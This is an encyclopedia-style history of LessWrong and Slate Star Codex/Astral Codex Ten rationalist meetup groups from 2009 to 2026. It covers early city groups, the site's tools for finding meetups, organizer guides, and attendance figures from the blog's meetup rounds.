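# LessWrong Meetup Groups and the Rationalist Meetup Network, 2009 to 2026

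## How the first city groups formed, 2009 to 2011

LessWrong meetups are in-person gatherings of people who read LessWrong, a group blog and forum about better reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). Volunteers usually run them in cafés, pubs or private homes. Some meetups happen once, while others have grown into city groups whose members see each other every week and in some cases live together. People in this circle call themselves rationalists, or "aspiring rationalists", meaning that they study and practice ways of thinking more accurately.

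LessWrong's first readers came from Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, where Eliezer Yudkowsky also wrote before LessWrong opened in 2009. Several early groups took the older blog's name. Yudkowsky was also a founder of the Singularity Institute, an AI research nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The institute organized a conference called the Singularity Summit, and readers often met around its dates. The New Atlantis (2009) covered the conference when it came to New York. A second wave of people arrived from 2017 through Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, and later through its successor, Astral Codex Ten, which opened in 2021.

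Nearly everything known about the first groups comes from the people who ran or attended them. Their accounts are good on dates and places but weaker on why a group grew, because the same few people made the changes and judged the results.

### London

On 4 April 2009 six readers met in the café above a Waterstone's bookshop in London and stayed for a little over three hours. They played a version of the party game werewolf, according to *The First London Rationalist Meetup* (Tomasz, 2009). The players had to estimate Mexico's yearly maize production, which none of them knew, while a hidden deceiver among them tried to spoil the answer. For most steps of the estimate, they talked first and then took the median of their guesses.

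Their first estimate started from what Mexicans eat. They assumed 100 million people, each eating 3,000 kilocalories a day, with 30 percent of that from maize, then added 50 percent for animal feed, biofuel and other uses. This gave 44.3 million tons a year. Tomasz did not list the energy content they assumed for maize, but the other numbers imply about 1,100 kilocalories per kilogram. Dried grain has more than three times as much, which would have lowered the estimate to about 13.5 million tons. Tomasz noticed afterwards that the group had been picturing maize with the cob still on.

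They then hid that answer and made a second estimate, starting from land area. Estimating Mexico's area took them a surprisingly long time. They drew the country from memory and reasoned from American time zones and the border changes after the Mexican-American War. They assumed that half the land grew crops and a third of that grew maize, with ten plants per square meter and 500 grams per plant. This time they got 2,600 million tons.

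The figure on Wikipedia was 22.5 million. The first estimate was too high by a factor of about two, and the second by a factor of more than a hundred. Tomasz also looked up most of the intermediate quantities, which shows where the second estimate went wrong.

| Step | Group's guess | Actual figure | Guess divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of Mexico | 3,125,000 km² | 1,972,550 km² | 1.6 |
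| Share of land under crops | 50% | 13% | 3.8 |
| Share of that land under maize | 33% | about 29% | 1.1 |
| Yield per km² | 5,000 tons | 286 tons | 17.5 |

All four guesses were too high, and their errors multiplied to a factor of about 120. Nobody at the table knew much about farming, and taking the median protects a group against one wild guess but not when everyone errs in the same direction.

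Tomasz distrusted the second answer enough to bet against it at 10,000 to 1, staking a £100 donation to the Singularity Institute against a penny. The others mostly agreed with him. All six then gave a final figure before looking up the answer. Their guesses ranged from 75 to 650 million tons, all above the first estimate, so the bad second answer had raised the guesses even of people who disbelieved it.

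The deceiver, Julian, had little to do with any of this. He explained in the comments that he knew too little about maize to mislead the group convincingly and could only add noise. His boldest attempt was proposing that Mexicans get 80 percent of their calories from maize. The group settled on 30 percent, and one player said the 80 percent figure had given him away. Tomasz thought the players "were confused enough without any active help". A reader suggested that players would get more realistic practice at handling bad faith if the deceiver pushed for a high or a low answer.

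The group spent the rest of the afternoon on option pricing, quantum computers, the prospects of advanced AI and a joke method of splitting the bill. Tomasz expected to meet again in about a month. A year later, a reader arranging a London meetup for 4 April 2010 wrote that he did not know whether the old meetings were still going on. By June 2010, another volunteer was announcing "the next" London meetup, at a pub near Holborn, and asking someone to stand in for him because of an emergency at home.

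### New York

Twenty days after the London game, about 15 people came to an evening gathering that Hanson organized while he was in New York for a conference on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. According to LessWrong Wiki's *NYC meetup group* (2018), they enjoyed it enough to want a regular event. Will Ryan, who wrote on LessWrong as Cosmos, handed out his business cards and set up a mailing list, and the group became Overcoming Bias NYC. The wiki's history of the next two years follows Ryan's own account almost word for word, so the two are not independent sources.

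At first the members met at irregular times and places. Jasen Murray, the most enthusiastic of them, changed this in August 2009 by promising to be at a fixed place twice a month for at least two hours. According to a comment by the group's organizer under *NY-area OB/LW meetup Saturday 10/3 7 PM* (2009), Murray would be at a bake shop on Broadway one Saturday morning and one Tuesday evening a month, and would stay whether or not anyone else came. Several people began to come every time. Ryan attributed this partly to their liking Murray. The promise also meant that anyone who came would find at least one other person there.

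Murray left in April 2010 to run a visiting fellows program at the Singularity Institute, and Ryan took over. The group went from two meetings a month to one a week, with games every other week, and moved most meetings from a diner to a private home to avoid the noise and the need to order food. Members began discussing particular problems more than general theory. They also agreed to stop talking for a while about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and how to make it safe. Ryan credited these changes together with turning a discussion club into a social group that worked on its members' lives. He reported no separate effect for the pause in AI talk, though it removed a subject that could easily have filled every evening, given who the members were.

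In June the group began holding strategy sessions for members who asked for help with their plans, and Ryan started greeting people with hugs, a habit that spread.

That October Ryan told everyone on the mailing list to reply or be removed. He wanted to know how many people he had and to stir up the committed ones. By his account, things then sped up. More women joined what had been an almost entirely male group, members set weekly goals and reported on them, and Andrew Rettek began lecturing on the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. Members said they were much happier. But visitors from the West Coast were bringing their own ideas in the same months, and Ryan's only measure of happiness was what people told him. The purge may have helped, or it may simply have removed from view the people who had already lost interest.

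Ryan published his advice to other organizers on 17 March 2011 as *Less Wrong NYC: Case Study of a Successful Rationalist Chapter*. The essay depends on the claim that the members were friends first. Ryan wrote that almost all the growth had come from members inviting people they knew, and hardly any from new readers of the blog. One woman in the group commented that she had joined this way, and recommended ordinary networking to a Bay Area reader who expected gender balance to be a significant challenge there.

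Much of the practical advice follows from Murray's example. Most members will only attend, so one person has to take charge. That person should announce a time, place and topic and then hear objections, because polling everyone first leads to long indecision. Ryan also thought that large discussions were enjoyable but rarely changed anyone's mind, and that the useful insights came from conversations among two or three people, or four at most. He wanted members to ask the group for help when they doubted their own judgment, and to keep in touch with rationalists elsewhere who could offer an outside view of the group's ideas.

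By then the group was outgrowing the home where it met. Ryan planned to divide it into three groups, each meeting weekly and open to everyone. Rettek would lead one at Columbia University, teaching rationality through the study of cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment. Ryan would lead a group on self-development, and Zvi Mowshowitz would continue the discussions and game nights while trying new formats. In March 2011 the plan was too new to have results, and seven years later the wiki listed only a main group.

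An organizer in Sydney called the essay exactly what he had been looking for. Readers in thinly populated places had more trouble applying it. One, who couldn't travel or move for medical reasons, estimated that the area had two or three orders of magnitude fewer rationalists than a group would need. Ryan advised people who had to move anyway to choose a place with more rationalists, preferably New York. A member of the New York group admitted in the comments that some newcomers came once or a few times and then stopped, rarely giving a reason, and that he had no good data on them. The group had turned against only one person, a disruptive drinker. After several hours of debate, it asked him to come sober, and he chose not to return.

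Ryan had also mentioned that several members ended relationships in the autumn of 2010 and that some began new ones within the group. One reader replied, "Cult alert." Yudkowsky answered that the breakups were to be expected, because people who join learn about the sunk cost fallacy (sticking with something because of what one has already put into it) while meeting single people who handle quarrels well. He added that he was sick of hearing the word "cult" whenever rationalists tried to coordinate "as well as a model railroad club".

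One critic of his argument replied that any close-knit group will produce couples, even one whose members have only bad breath in common, so the new relationships were not evidence that rationality makes people attractive. Another reader, who had seen a real cult first-hand and did not think the New York group resembled one, said that people who learn to ignore sunk costs will leave unhappy relationships sooner anyway.

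The breakups are consistent with all of these explanations, so they don't show which is right. Ryan's essay provides better evidence, but that evidence is mixed. He wanted members to become more sociable with everyone, and he welcomed criticism from outside. He also thought a member should treat disagreement from the whole group as strong evidence of being wrong, and he hoped many members would eventually live together. Hanson himself had warned that the pleasure of sharing a widely rejected belief with friends can poison the mind. A writer at the economics site Econlib asked whether Hanson should therefore stop holding meetups around the world.

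Yudkowsky wrote more about the group's direction in *Epistle to the New York Less Wrongians* (2011), an essay that he sent to its members between his first and second visits and posted that April. He called them "the first group of LW-style rationalists to form a real community" and a forerunner of a worldwide one. He advised them to stay on track as they grew, which to him meant inventing and testing systematic methods for making people "awesome", and having enough fun at it that others would want to join. Ryan would have agreed about the fun, but testing is harder, and a group of happy friends can easily neglect it.

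In July 2012, the *New York Observer* ran a cover story by Nitasha Tiku on the city's "Futurist Set". Readers argued over it in a LessWrong thread, *Article about LW*. One objected that the reporter had gathered material at a private party, while another thought it remarkable that almost nothing in the piece was false. A former member of the New York group cheerfully confirmed that they did silly things, such as lying in cuddle piles, and did not much care about looking dignified. The reader who had started the thread did not recognize the Toronto and Waterloo groups in the story. Another said the same of London and Edinburgh, and thought New York and Berkeley "massively different in kind" from groups nearly anywhere else. McCabe, writing from inside the New York group that summer, similarly said in *New York Less Wrong* that physical contact, karaoke and trips outdoors had set it apart from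 earlier groups. What worked in New York therefore might not work in a city with only a few readers.

### Boston

Boston's start was more typical. Readers there met in October and November 2009, both times because rationalists from elsewhere were visiting. Everyone seemed to agree that they should meet regularly, but no one set a date. The 2010 notice *Boston area meetup April 18* scheduled meetings for the third Sunday of every month, at the same café in Cambridge, Massachusetts, unless somebody announced otherwise. The organizer thought there were enough local readers to meet without a visitor as the occasion.

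Meeting on a fixed date kept the group going, as it had in New York, but the meetings stayed small. One reader who had thought of starting a Boston group himself gave up the idea because so few people came to the first meetings. In March 2011 a member of "the Cambridge meetup group", very probably this one, wrote that it had a core of regulars but had not grown much beyond them.

### Berkeley and the Bay Area

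Readers in the San Francisco Bay Area had been meeting since before LessWrong existed. In his notice for a dinner with Hanson, *Classic Sichuan in Millbrae, Thu Feb 21, 7pm* (2008), Yudkowsky counted 15 people who would definitely come and 27 who might. That October Mike Howard tried to arrange another dinner, in San Jose, to coincide with the Singularity Summit. The comments under *Bay Area Meetup for Singularity Summit* could illustrate Ryan's later warning about polls. Howard asked for preferred days, and Saturday won four to three. He then asked for restaurants, got almost no answers, and remarked that it was becoming an interesting experiment in the diffusion of responsibility. He finally picked an Italian restaurant himself and booked a table for 21.

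One reader in the same thread complained that three extroverts had dominated a round table of twelve at the previous Bay Area meetup. The next organizer, Robin Gane-McCalla, planned regular meetings and announced the first in *Bay Area Meetup 11/17 8PM Menlo Park* (2008). It would be held in a room with seating instead of a restaurant, so that people could talk. In July 2009 readers met in Santa Clara (*Jul 12 Bay Area meetup*), in the house where most of the Singularity Institute's summer interns were living. One guest enjoyed the evening but asked for name tags, a host to greet people and a game to break the ice.

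The Berkeley group began a year later, in the summer of 2010, when Lucas Sloan held his first meetup there with seven people. By March 2011 about 40 were coming. Sloan was proud of the turnout but unhappy with the meetups. For two months he had been hearing enthusiastic reports from people who had visited New York, and days after Ryan's essay appeared he wrote that his meetings lacked what New York had. He was friendly with everyone who came but hadn't become friends with them.

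Sloan blamed the meetup's size and its monthly schedule. With 40 people there, four hours allowed about six minutes with each of the other 39, too little for a good conversation with everyone. The crowd split into about ten groups of four, which was within the limit Ryan recommended, but people kept moving between conversations as their interest changed, so they did not get to know even a few of the others well. At the first meetup, all seven people had taken part in a single conversation, which Sloan had found more satisfying than anything since. He also thought that people who saw each other once a month half forgot one another in between, and that a monthly event encouraged lofty "rational" topics at the expense of the small talk from which friendships grow.

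Sloan reasoned that more meetings would help with both, since people who can come next week feel less pressure to come this week. From 23 March 2011 he hosted a dinner every Wednesday at a Berkeley Starbucks, and Shannon Friedman and Divia Melwani hosted another every Thursday in Mountain View. The "official" meetup, to which members could bring newcomers, was still held one Saturday a month. A commenter warned that if there was always another dinner next week and none of them had a topic, people might never find a reason to come to this one, and suggested simple themes. Sloan called his plan only a partial solution and did not expect extra meetings to produce a community by themselves.

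### Which group is the oldest

The Millbrae dinner took place 14 months before Hanson's New York evening, and London's maize game 20 days before it. New York was therefore not the first group to meet, although LessWrong's *Meetups & Local Communities* page describes it as the oldest of the rationalist communities, "around since 2009". New York had also had an earlier meetup. In *New York OB Meetup (ad-hoc) on Monday, Mar 24, @6pm*, Yudkowsky (2008) invited Overcoming Bias readers to a Starbucks on Astor Place, and more than a dozen replied that they would come or try to. No regular meetings followed from it.

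New York has a much better claim based on unbroken activity. Its members met occasionally from April 2009, on fixed dates from late that summer, and every week from April 2010. The LessWrong Wiki page lists them as still meeting weekly in November 2017, with 7 to 15 people at a time, and again in March 2018. It is unclear whether London's first series lasted a year, since the reader who arranged the April 2010 meetup did not know if it was still running. Boston had no regular meeting date until 2010.

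It is unclear whether the Bay Area group was new or continued an earlier one. Sloan's start with seven people suggests a new group, since the earlier meetups had filled restaurant tables. But the apparent gap may partly reflect where organizers posted their notices. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Bay Area Meetup Wed 12/10 @8pm*, asked readers to sign up on Meetup.com for future announcements because the organizers did not want to use the main blog every time. Meetings could therefore have continued through 2009 and 2010 without being mentioned on the blog. New York is the oldest group with a continuous record, though the Bay Area may have an older group whose meetings nobody recorded.

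## How LessWrong helped readers find and start groups, 2009 to 2026

In April 2011 a reader in St. Petersburg, Florida, wrote on LessWrong that they hadn't posted a notice for a local meetup because they were sure no other members lived in Central Florida. Another reader replied that they lived there too and would be interested.

A city can have enough LessWrong readers for a group while each of them believes there are no others, and few people will reserve a table when they don't know whether anyone else will come. Most of the tools that LessWrong's developers and readers built from 2009 onwards addressed some version of this problem.

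### Threads, a calendar and a wiki list

The first tool was a comment thread called "Where are we?", which Paul Crowley posted on 2 April 2009, two days before the London meetup. He wrote a comment for each part of the world, and readers could reply under it to say where they lived. He thought there were too few readers to need an automated system. The thread drew 313 comments, by LessWrong's count. One woman would say only that she lived in the western United States, because a more exact answer could reveal her identity. In another early thread, *Interested in a European LessWrong meetup*, a reader noticed that the user preferences had a location field and asked someone to plot the data. Readers could not add themselves to LessWrong's own map until 2019.

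In the autumn of 2009, a volunteer set up a shared calendar, announced it in *LW Meetup Google Calendar*, and promised to add any meetup posted on the site. One reader copied a New Haven meetup from the calendar's Eastern time version and found it listed at 11 p.m. A few weeks later, according to the thread *Less Wrong / Overcoming Bias meet-up groups*, a reader followed the calendar to the New York group's bake shop on Broadway and found nobody. The group had outgrown the shop and moved the week before. A member apologized and recommended the mailing list, but that did little to help people who had not yet met the group.

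The calendar also didn't help readers find groups in cities where nobody had scheduled anything. Readers in Ottawa and Washington used the comments under it to ask whether other readers lived nearby. That winter Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, toured Boston, Philadelphia, New Orleans and several Florida cities, hoping to get groups started.

LessWrong's wiki eventually listed groups by city. Volunteers updated the list by hand, and it easily went out of date. For example, the entry for Columbus, Ohio, in LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong meetups (deprecated)* describes the group as on hiatus and, just below, as very active.

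### The meetup form of 2011

By the spring of 2011 organizers were announcing meetups in ordinary posts, which moderators promoted to the front page. One reader that April found three meetup notices there, followed by a thread of quotations, two more meetup notices and only then some of the writing the site was meant for. Critics feared that newcomers would think LessWrong was only a meetup community. Others liked seeing that real people were getting together, and one wanted the notices to stay until nearly every major city with many English speakers had a group. A volunteer who had worked on the site said that people got more votes for complaining about the notices than for fixing anything.

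Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute took on the job of consolidating meetup announcements. Organizers would post in the less prominent Discussion section, and every Friday she would publish a front-page post linking to all the meetups planned for the next two weeks.

That summer Trike, the software firm that maintained the site, added an "Add new meetup" form and a sidebar list headed "Nearby meetups". The list showed Melbourne to a reader in Waco, Texas. The developer explained that organizers had so far entered only three meetups, so the list was correctly showing the nearest three. Houston and Austin had meetups, but their organizers had announced them the old way instead of using the form. The reader still found it disconcerting to see Australia listed as nearby and wondered why Melbourne appeared above Seattle.

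The sorting was not really to blame, because the list could only show meetups that someone had entered. The developer expected the Australian entries to drop off within days, and suggested that anyone far from a meetup could organize one. Other readers wanted the list to leave out meetups more than about 500 miles away, or just to be labeled "upcoming". Another reader complained that it showed a Bay Area meetup eight hours' drive away but not the weekly one in Irvine, two hours away.

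The form was supposed to make the Friday posts unnecessary, but they were back by September. *Weekly LW Meetups* was still going out in November 2014, with a request that readers report any "regular" group that had stopped meeting.

### Notices by email and maps made by readers

In November 2012 the developers added email alerts for people whose city had no meetup yet. Members could enter a location and tick a box to receive an email when someone announced a new meetup there (Louie, 2012, *Sign up to be notified about new LW meetups in your area*). The organizer would not see their addresses. The alerts gave organizers a better reason to use the site, and one who had been posting only to a local mailing list said he would probably start listing meetups on LessWrong again.

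But the email went out only after someone had committed to a time and place. Commenters asked for information that a hesitant organizer would want beforehand, such as who lived nearby or how many members were within a given distance. In March 2015, a reader called acchan tried to provide this with a public map where people could place their own markers. It required no registration, but acchan deleted the markers of people others couldn't contact. Commenters soon found that the site's chat channel had a separate map with 28 names. A third map, for readers of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, had many more entries than acchan's. Acchan invited people on the chat channel's map to move to the new one, but six of the names matched neither a LessWrong account nor anyone on the channel.

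### The community page

Before LessWrong moved to new software in 2018, the people planning the move discussed how to keep inactive groups off a new map. One proposed asking organizers every six months whether their meetup was still happening, or encouraging them to publish short summaries of their meetings, which would show that the group was active and tell newcomers what it was like. Another worried that summaries would make people ashamed if their meetup was just a social club, or lead them to choose activities that sounded good in writing.

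*LW Update 3/14*, in March 2018, announced a page that showed ongoing local groups and events on a large central map, which readers could filter. Each group had its own page, which opened with a welcome post containing suggested questions for the organizer to answer. Events could belong to a group or stand alone, and readers could comment and vote on them as they did on posts.

Each group could choose one or more of four types:

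- LessWrong
- SlateStarCodex, for readers of Scott Alexander's blog
- Effective Altruism, for people in the movement that tries to find and do what helps others most
- MIRIx, for people working on the research problems of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The types showed visitors what to expect and let readers with no LessWrong group nearby find an effective altruism group on the same map. Anyone could add an event to any group's page. The developers wanted to make meetups easy to set up first and planned to add permissions later.

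In April 2018 LessWrong's developers began listing events on the front page as well. Visitors who had not logged in saw the events with the most votes, while members who had entered a location saw the closest ones. One member in Australia was shown a meetup in Los Angeles. The reply in *LW Update 4/12/2018* (2018) was that this should happen less often as more groups listed themselves. The developers planned to hide events more than 1,000 miles away. They had considered a much shorter limit, but then a reader in the American Midwest might see no events, even though they might think a trip to New York worthwhile.

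A year later, a redesign described in *LW Update 2019-04-02* (2019) moved the community section from the front page to the navigation menu. The map returned to the front page that September for Slate Star Codex's annual round of meetups, as it had the year before.

That month the developers also let readers add personal pins to the map and get an alert once a chosen number of other people had added themselves within a chosen radius. Of all the tools, this one came closest to solving the Florida readers' problem, because people could learn that there were other readers nearby before anyone volunteered to organize. It still depended on people adding themselves to the map.

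### How Astral Codex Ten's meetups reach the map

Much of what the map shows comes from Alexander's blog, now called Astral Codex Ten. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021), the LessWrong team created an event and an account for every organizer in that year's round, so that organizers could get an email when someone said they were coming.

The blog's meetups coordinator explained the process in September 2023. Organizers send him their details, mostly through an online form, and he collects them in a spreadsheet. The day before the announcement, he uses one program to turn the spreadsheet into the text of the blog post and another to turn it into a data file, which he submits to LessWrong's codebase. A member of the LessWrong team checks the file and tests it against the site's database. When Alexander publishes his post, the team runs the import, which creates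 any events that do not already exist and gives control of each to the account that matches the organizer's email address.

From then on there are three lists, and their details can come to differ. Organizers can edit only their LessWrong event, and the coordinator is not notified when they change a date or location. New meetups also reach him by email after the announcement, sometimes from people who do not want a LessWrong account. A newcomer can therefore still go to the wrong place, as the New York reader did in 2009. Other errors are minor. Ethan's autumn 2025 listing, *Dallas* (2025), was labeled "SSC" more than four years after the blog changed its name, and it described the event as that year's spring meetup. *San Francisco ACX Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) called its event the fall meetup. The organizers had probably reused older text.

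The arrangement continued in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026) called for organizers and said that anyone who could fill in an online form and then turn up was qualified. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) then listed more than 180 cities, thanked the LessWrong team for its help and promised a map on the community page. Early that year, LessWrong's *Community* page had sections for global events, nearby events, online groups, local groups and resources, and its listings included February meetups in Bengaluru and Bologna.

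Organizers also kept using plain comment threads. In *Secular Solstice Roundup 2026*, posted in November, Screwtape (2026) asked organizers of Solstice, a winter ceremony of songs and readings, to comment with their times and places, much as Crowley had asked readers to do in 2009. The Boston entry linked to Facebook.

### Facebook, mailing lists and Meetup.com

The planners of the 2018 page had expected this. One of them, who had studied the technology while working at the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought a map would be easy to build. The obstacle was Facebook, which organizers already used for their events and which did the job better than LessWrong could hope to. He suggested listing communities instead, each with a contact and a link to the site where it planned its events. These entries would need less upkeep, and groups could keep the tools they had. Another planner wanted the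 page to serve both someone who had just moved to Austin and someone looking for a one-time party, and the finished page listed groups for the first and events for the second.

The groups on the old wiki list used a variety of online services. Toronto organized everything on Meetup.com, a paid service for advertising local groups, while Ottawa had stopped advertising there. Montreal had replaced its Google Groups mailing list with Facebook, but Los Angeles used Google Groups and had a quiet Facebook page. St. Petersburg in Russia used the social network VK. More recently, ohmurphy used Partiful, a newer service, to send invitations to a weekly games night in Boston (*Reflections on 37 weeks of hosting EA/LW/ACX board games*, 2026).

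A public directory can be valuable even when a group does all its planning elsewhere, because newcomers do not know that the group's mailing list exists. Regulars who are already on the list have little need for LessWrong.

### Three guides for organizers

In December 2010 Louie asked on LessWrong whether there was a guide to setting up a meetup. Five weeks later, Salamon posted *Starting a LW meet-up is easy*, in which she explained that an organizer only had to pick a time and place, announce them and turn up with a sign. If nobody came, the organizer would only have spent a few hours reading a book in a restaurant. She encouraged people who had never posted on the site to try it.

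Kaj Sotala's 2012 booklet, *How to Run a Successful Less Wrong Meetup*, went to the other extreme, with 33 pages that draw on consultations with more than a dozen organizers. It covers conflicts, the roles a group needs to fill, ways to revive an inactive group, and nearly 20 games and exercises. A commenter pointed out an obstacle that the booklet had missed. The "Add new meetup" button appeared only for members with more than two points of karma, the score that users earn from one another's votes, so the newcomers whom Salamon had encouraged would not have seen it. Sotala admitted that everyone working on the guide had enough karma not to have noticed.

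The third guide, maia's *Meetup Cookbook* (2018), described how a married couple had run weekly meetups in Washington and San Francisco with less and less effort. Attendance in Washington had grown from 0–3 people to a steady 7–10. The couple planned topics six months ahead, reused the ones that worked, and used a short program to post each notice in four places. They found that asking people to RSVP was mostly a waste of time, but that attendance was low when they posted a notice only a day ahead. For a new group, maia recommended promising to be at the venue for fixed hours, the method that had worked for Murray in New York.

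Salamon's page is enough to get someone to a first meetup. The *Cookbook* is more useful to a tired organizer planning the fiftieth, and Sotala's booklet is more useful to a group that has begun to quarrel. None of the three tested its advice. In a comment on Sotala's announcement, maia asked whether anyone had measured how meetups affected people's happiness or their ability to reach their goals. Another commenter could offer only surveys that asked about attendance and well-being.

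Organizers could also only advise one another about misconduct. In September 2012 Douglas Reay started a thread on how to deal with someone being "creepy" at a meetup. It drew 776 comments, more than any other post that LessWrong lists under meetups. Reay linked to articles about behavior that makes others feel unsafe, and argued that a group must visibly act when someone has been told to stop and does not. He later complained that readers were criticizing his summary instead of suggesting what a person in that position should do. Organizers could turn to a mailing list and a Facebook group, both listed on LessWrong's *Less Wrong Meetup Group Resources* page, but neither could bar anyone from a meetup, so each group had to decide for itself, as New York had with its disruptive drinker.

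### Whether the tools created groups

The Friday posts are the best record of new groups. Posts headed "New LW Meetup" that link to the guide *Starting a LW meet-up is easy* date from 2013 to January 2017 and include notices for Nairobi, São Paulo, Saskatoon and Bogotá. Counting these posts would overstate the number of new groups, because they include groups that had restarted after more than a year, and some cities appear repeatedly, such as Prague in October 2014 and January 2015. The headings also don't show why anyone started a group. Notices for Hong Kong and Edinburgh linked to the guide within ten weeks of its publication, so those organizers had probably read it, but they may already have been planning a meetup.

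There is better evidence that the site helped people find existing groups. According to maia, who usually began by asking new people how they had heard about the meetup, most newcomers to the Washington and San Francisco meetups came through LessWrong. This is only one couple's experience in two large cities. Nobody appears to have published how many people signed up for the 2012 emails and the 2019 alerts or how often a first meetup followed, and both numbers would be needed to judge whether they worked.

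## How Slate Star Codex meetups joined the older groups, 2017 to 2026

In early 2017 Scott Alexander knew how many people in each city wanted a meetup, because he had asked in his latest survey of Slate Star Codex readers. LessWrong's organizers had spent years trying to find this out. In *SSC Meetup*, a post that March, he listed about 70 cities where ten or more readers had said yes, and he called for a volunteer in each. New York had 195 interested readers, six other cities had at least 100, and Warsaw and Milwaukee had ten each.

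The counts were rough. A Danish reader noticed that Alexander had put everyone from Denmark under Copenhagen, though the reader lived three and a half hours away. Alexander replied that he had at first combined nearby places to help small cities reach ten, then dropped the idea and forgot to undo it for Denmark. At least one reader in Oxford had named London on the survey because it was easy to reach and likely to have enough people.

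Alexander expected only a quarter of interested readers to come, so he warned volunteers in cities with fewer than 20 interested readers that they might meet just one or two people. Anyone who already ran a rationalist meetup could give him the date of the next one, if newcomers could easily join. Most people who wanted a Slate Star Codex (SSC) meetup had said they would settle for a general rationalist one.

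### The 2017 round

Alexander published the times and places in April, in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere*. He listed meetups in 62 cities and marked 14 entries as existing LessWrong groups that had agreed to welcome his readers. He missed at least one other group, in London, whose unmarked entry gave the pub near Holborn where the city's rationalists already met every other Sunday. Their organizer had offered it in case nobody arranged a separate event.

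The organizer of the Chicago meetup, mingyuan, analyzed the results in *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*. By her count, readers in 65 cities held meetups between 4 April and 20 May. Nine cities on Alexander's original list had no meetup, while five that were not on the list did.

She had reports from 43 of the 65. Attendance ranged from 3 to about 50, with a mean of 16.7. Turnout averaged about half the number of people who had expressed interest, twice what Alexander had predicted. It was probably lower in the largest cities. If New York was among the 43, its attendance of at most about 50 was no more than about a quarter of the number who had expressed interest.

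mingyuan worried about the missing third because she suspected that organizers were less likely to report a meetup that had gone badly, which would make the mean too high. If each of the 22 missing meetups had drawn only three people, the lowest attendance anyone reported, the mean for all 65 would have been about 12, which gives a rough lower limit. The same bias would also affect her finding that 25 of the 43 reported meetups had at least tentative plans to meet again. Nearly every organizer said that people wanted more meetups, but few had made definite arrangements.

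### The argument over merging

Existing rationality or LessWrong groups hosted about a fifth of the meetups. Some of them gained as many as 20 newcomers from Alexander's announcement, while others gained none. Only two reported whether newcomers returned, and at most 17 percent of their newcomers came to the following meeting. Two groups are too few to establish a rate, and mingyuan had no equivalent figure for new groups. The newcomers may have felt out of place among people who already knew one another, or they may just have been curious enough to attend once.

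She asked whether SSC groups should try to exist separately. In the 2017 survey, 50 percent of readers said they did not identify with LessWrong, and 54 percent said they did not identify with effective altruism. One organizer feared that rationalists with a shared background would outnumber the others, dominate the conversation, and put off new fans of the blog. Several organizers had already run into a milder form of this problem at meetups that mixed longtime community members with people who had just discovered SSC, or who had never read it and had come with a friend.

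On the other hand, mingyuan pointed out that in a small city, separate groups for SSC readers, rationalists, effective altruists and skeptics might all have too few members to keep going.

Alexander's survey seems to support both sides. Most readers who wanted a meetup would accept a rationalist one, while half of readers overall did not identify with LessWrong. These results cover different groups, and readers can reject the LessWrong label and still enjoy an evening with people who use it. The organizer's fear is more about who does the talking, which no survey question measured.

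Another organizer worried that meeting every two weeks would attract mostly hard-core fans, who would build a community that less involved people found unwelcoming. In 2019, however, a reader commented on the blog that the local SSC group grew quickly and felt more like a community after it went from one meeting a week to two. One meeting was for discussion and the other was a casual meal, so perhaps the variety helped as much as the frequency.

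### What different cities did

Organizers decided city by city whether Slate Star Codex meetups would join an existing group. Cologne's LessWrong group volunteered for the 2017 round of meetups, and the city never seems to have needed a separate Slate Star Codex group. The same organizer was still the contact in spring 2026, when Astral Codex Ten listed an April event that was also the monthly LessWrong social. The Manhattan entry in that spring's listings linked to the mailing list of Overcoming Bias NYC, the group Will Ryan had helped to start in 2009.

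A rationalist group, Applied Rationality Berlin, hosted the blog's spring 2026 meetup in Berlin. Milli (2026), in *ACX Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026*, expected 25 to 50 people, as in earlier years. Milli set up a chat group for that event alone and offered to add anyone who asked to the city's general rationality group, so people curious about the blog could come once without joining the general group.

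In Washington, the SSC and LessWrong groups were separate at first but had many of the same members. In 2017 Robi Rahman organized a new SSC meetup on the roof of an apartment building, and the LessWrong group held its own eight days later in the courtyard of the National Portrait Gallery. Rahman said that most people at the weekly rationalist meetup were SSC readers. By 2026 the address of the newsletter for Washington's meetups included both "ACX" and "rationality".

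Renamed groups are harder to trace. Alexander marked Ann Arbor's group as a LessWrong group in 2017, and the 2026 entry linked to an "SSC rationalist" group on Meetup.com, which may be the old group under a new name or a successor. Chicago's entry also changed, from a LessWrong group to Chicago Rationality, a name that refers to neither blog. The Boston mailing list where *Boston ACX Everywhere* (Crossman, 2025) announced a September picnic in the park has both of Alexander's blogs in its name.

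Some groups merged with effective altruists instead. The organizer in Timișoara, Romania, promised a table sign reading "ACX-EA". In Hobart, Australia, the sort of small city mingyuan had in mind, the local effective altruism group had started from an earlier spring meetup. The organizer planned to try combining the two in May 2026.

### Alexander's tour in 2019

By autumn 2019, mingyuan was Slate Star Codex's official meetup coordinator. Alexander promoted that year's round of meetups by traveling around the United States and attending as many as he could. He reported the results on the blog, using a survey mingyuan had sent to organizers.

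Volunteers had planned 111 meetups. Organizers confirmed that 81 took place, and Alexander did not know what happened to the other 30. In all, 1,476 people attended, about a quarter of them in Boston (140), New York (120) and Berkeley (105). About 50 of the meetups had ten people or fewer.

An organizer in Medellín, Colombia, reported an attendance of one. Alexander was sorry to hear it, but the organizer commented that it had been a great time, because mingyuan had said organizers only had to go to a coffee shop with a book. A couple of weeks later, another reader in the city got in touch.

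Alexander estimated that attendance was about 2.3 times what the same cities usually had. It was 6.1 times as high as usual where he appeared in person and 1.6 times elsewhere. All three numbers depend on organizers' memories, and many organizers had only a vague idea of their normal attendance or had no regular group to compare with. Alexander had also chosen to visit the biggest meetups. The 1.6 figure is the best guide to how much the blog could raise a group's attendance without him there, although it describes only one day.

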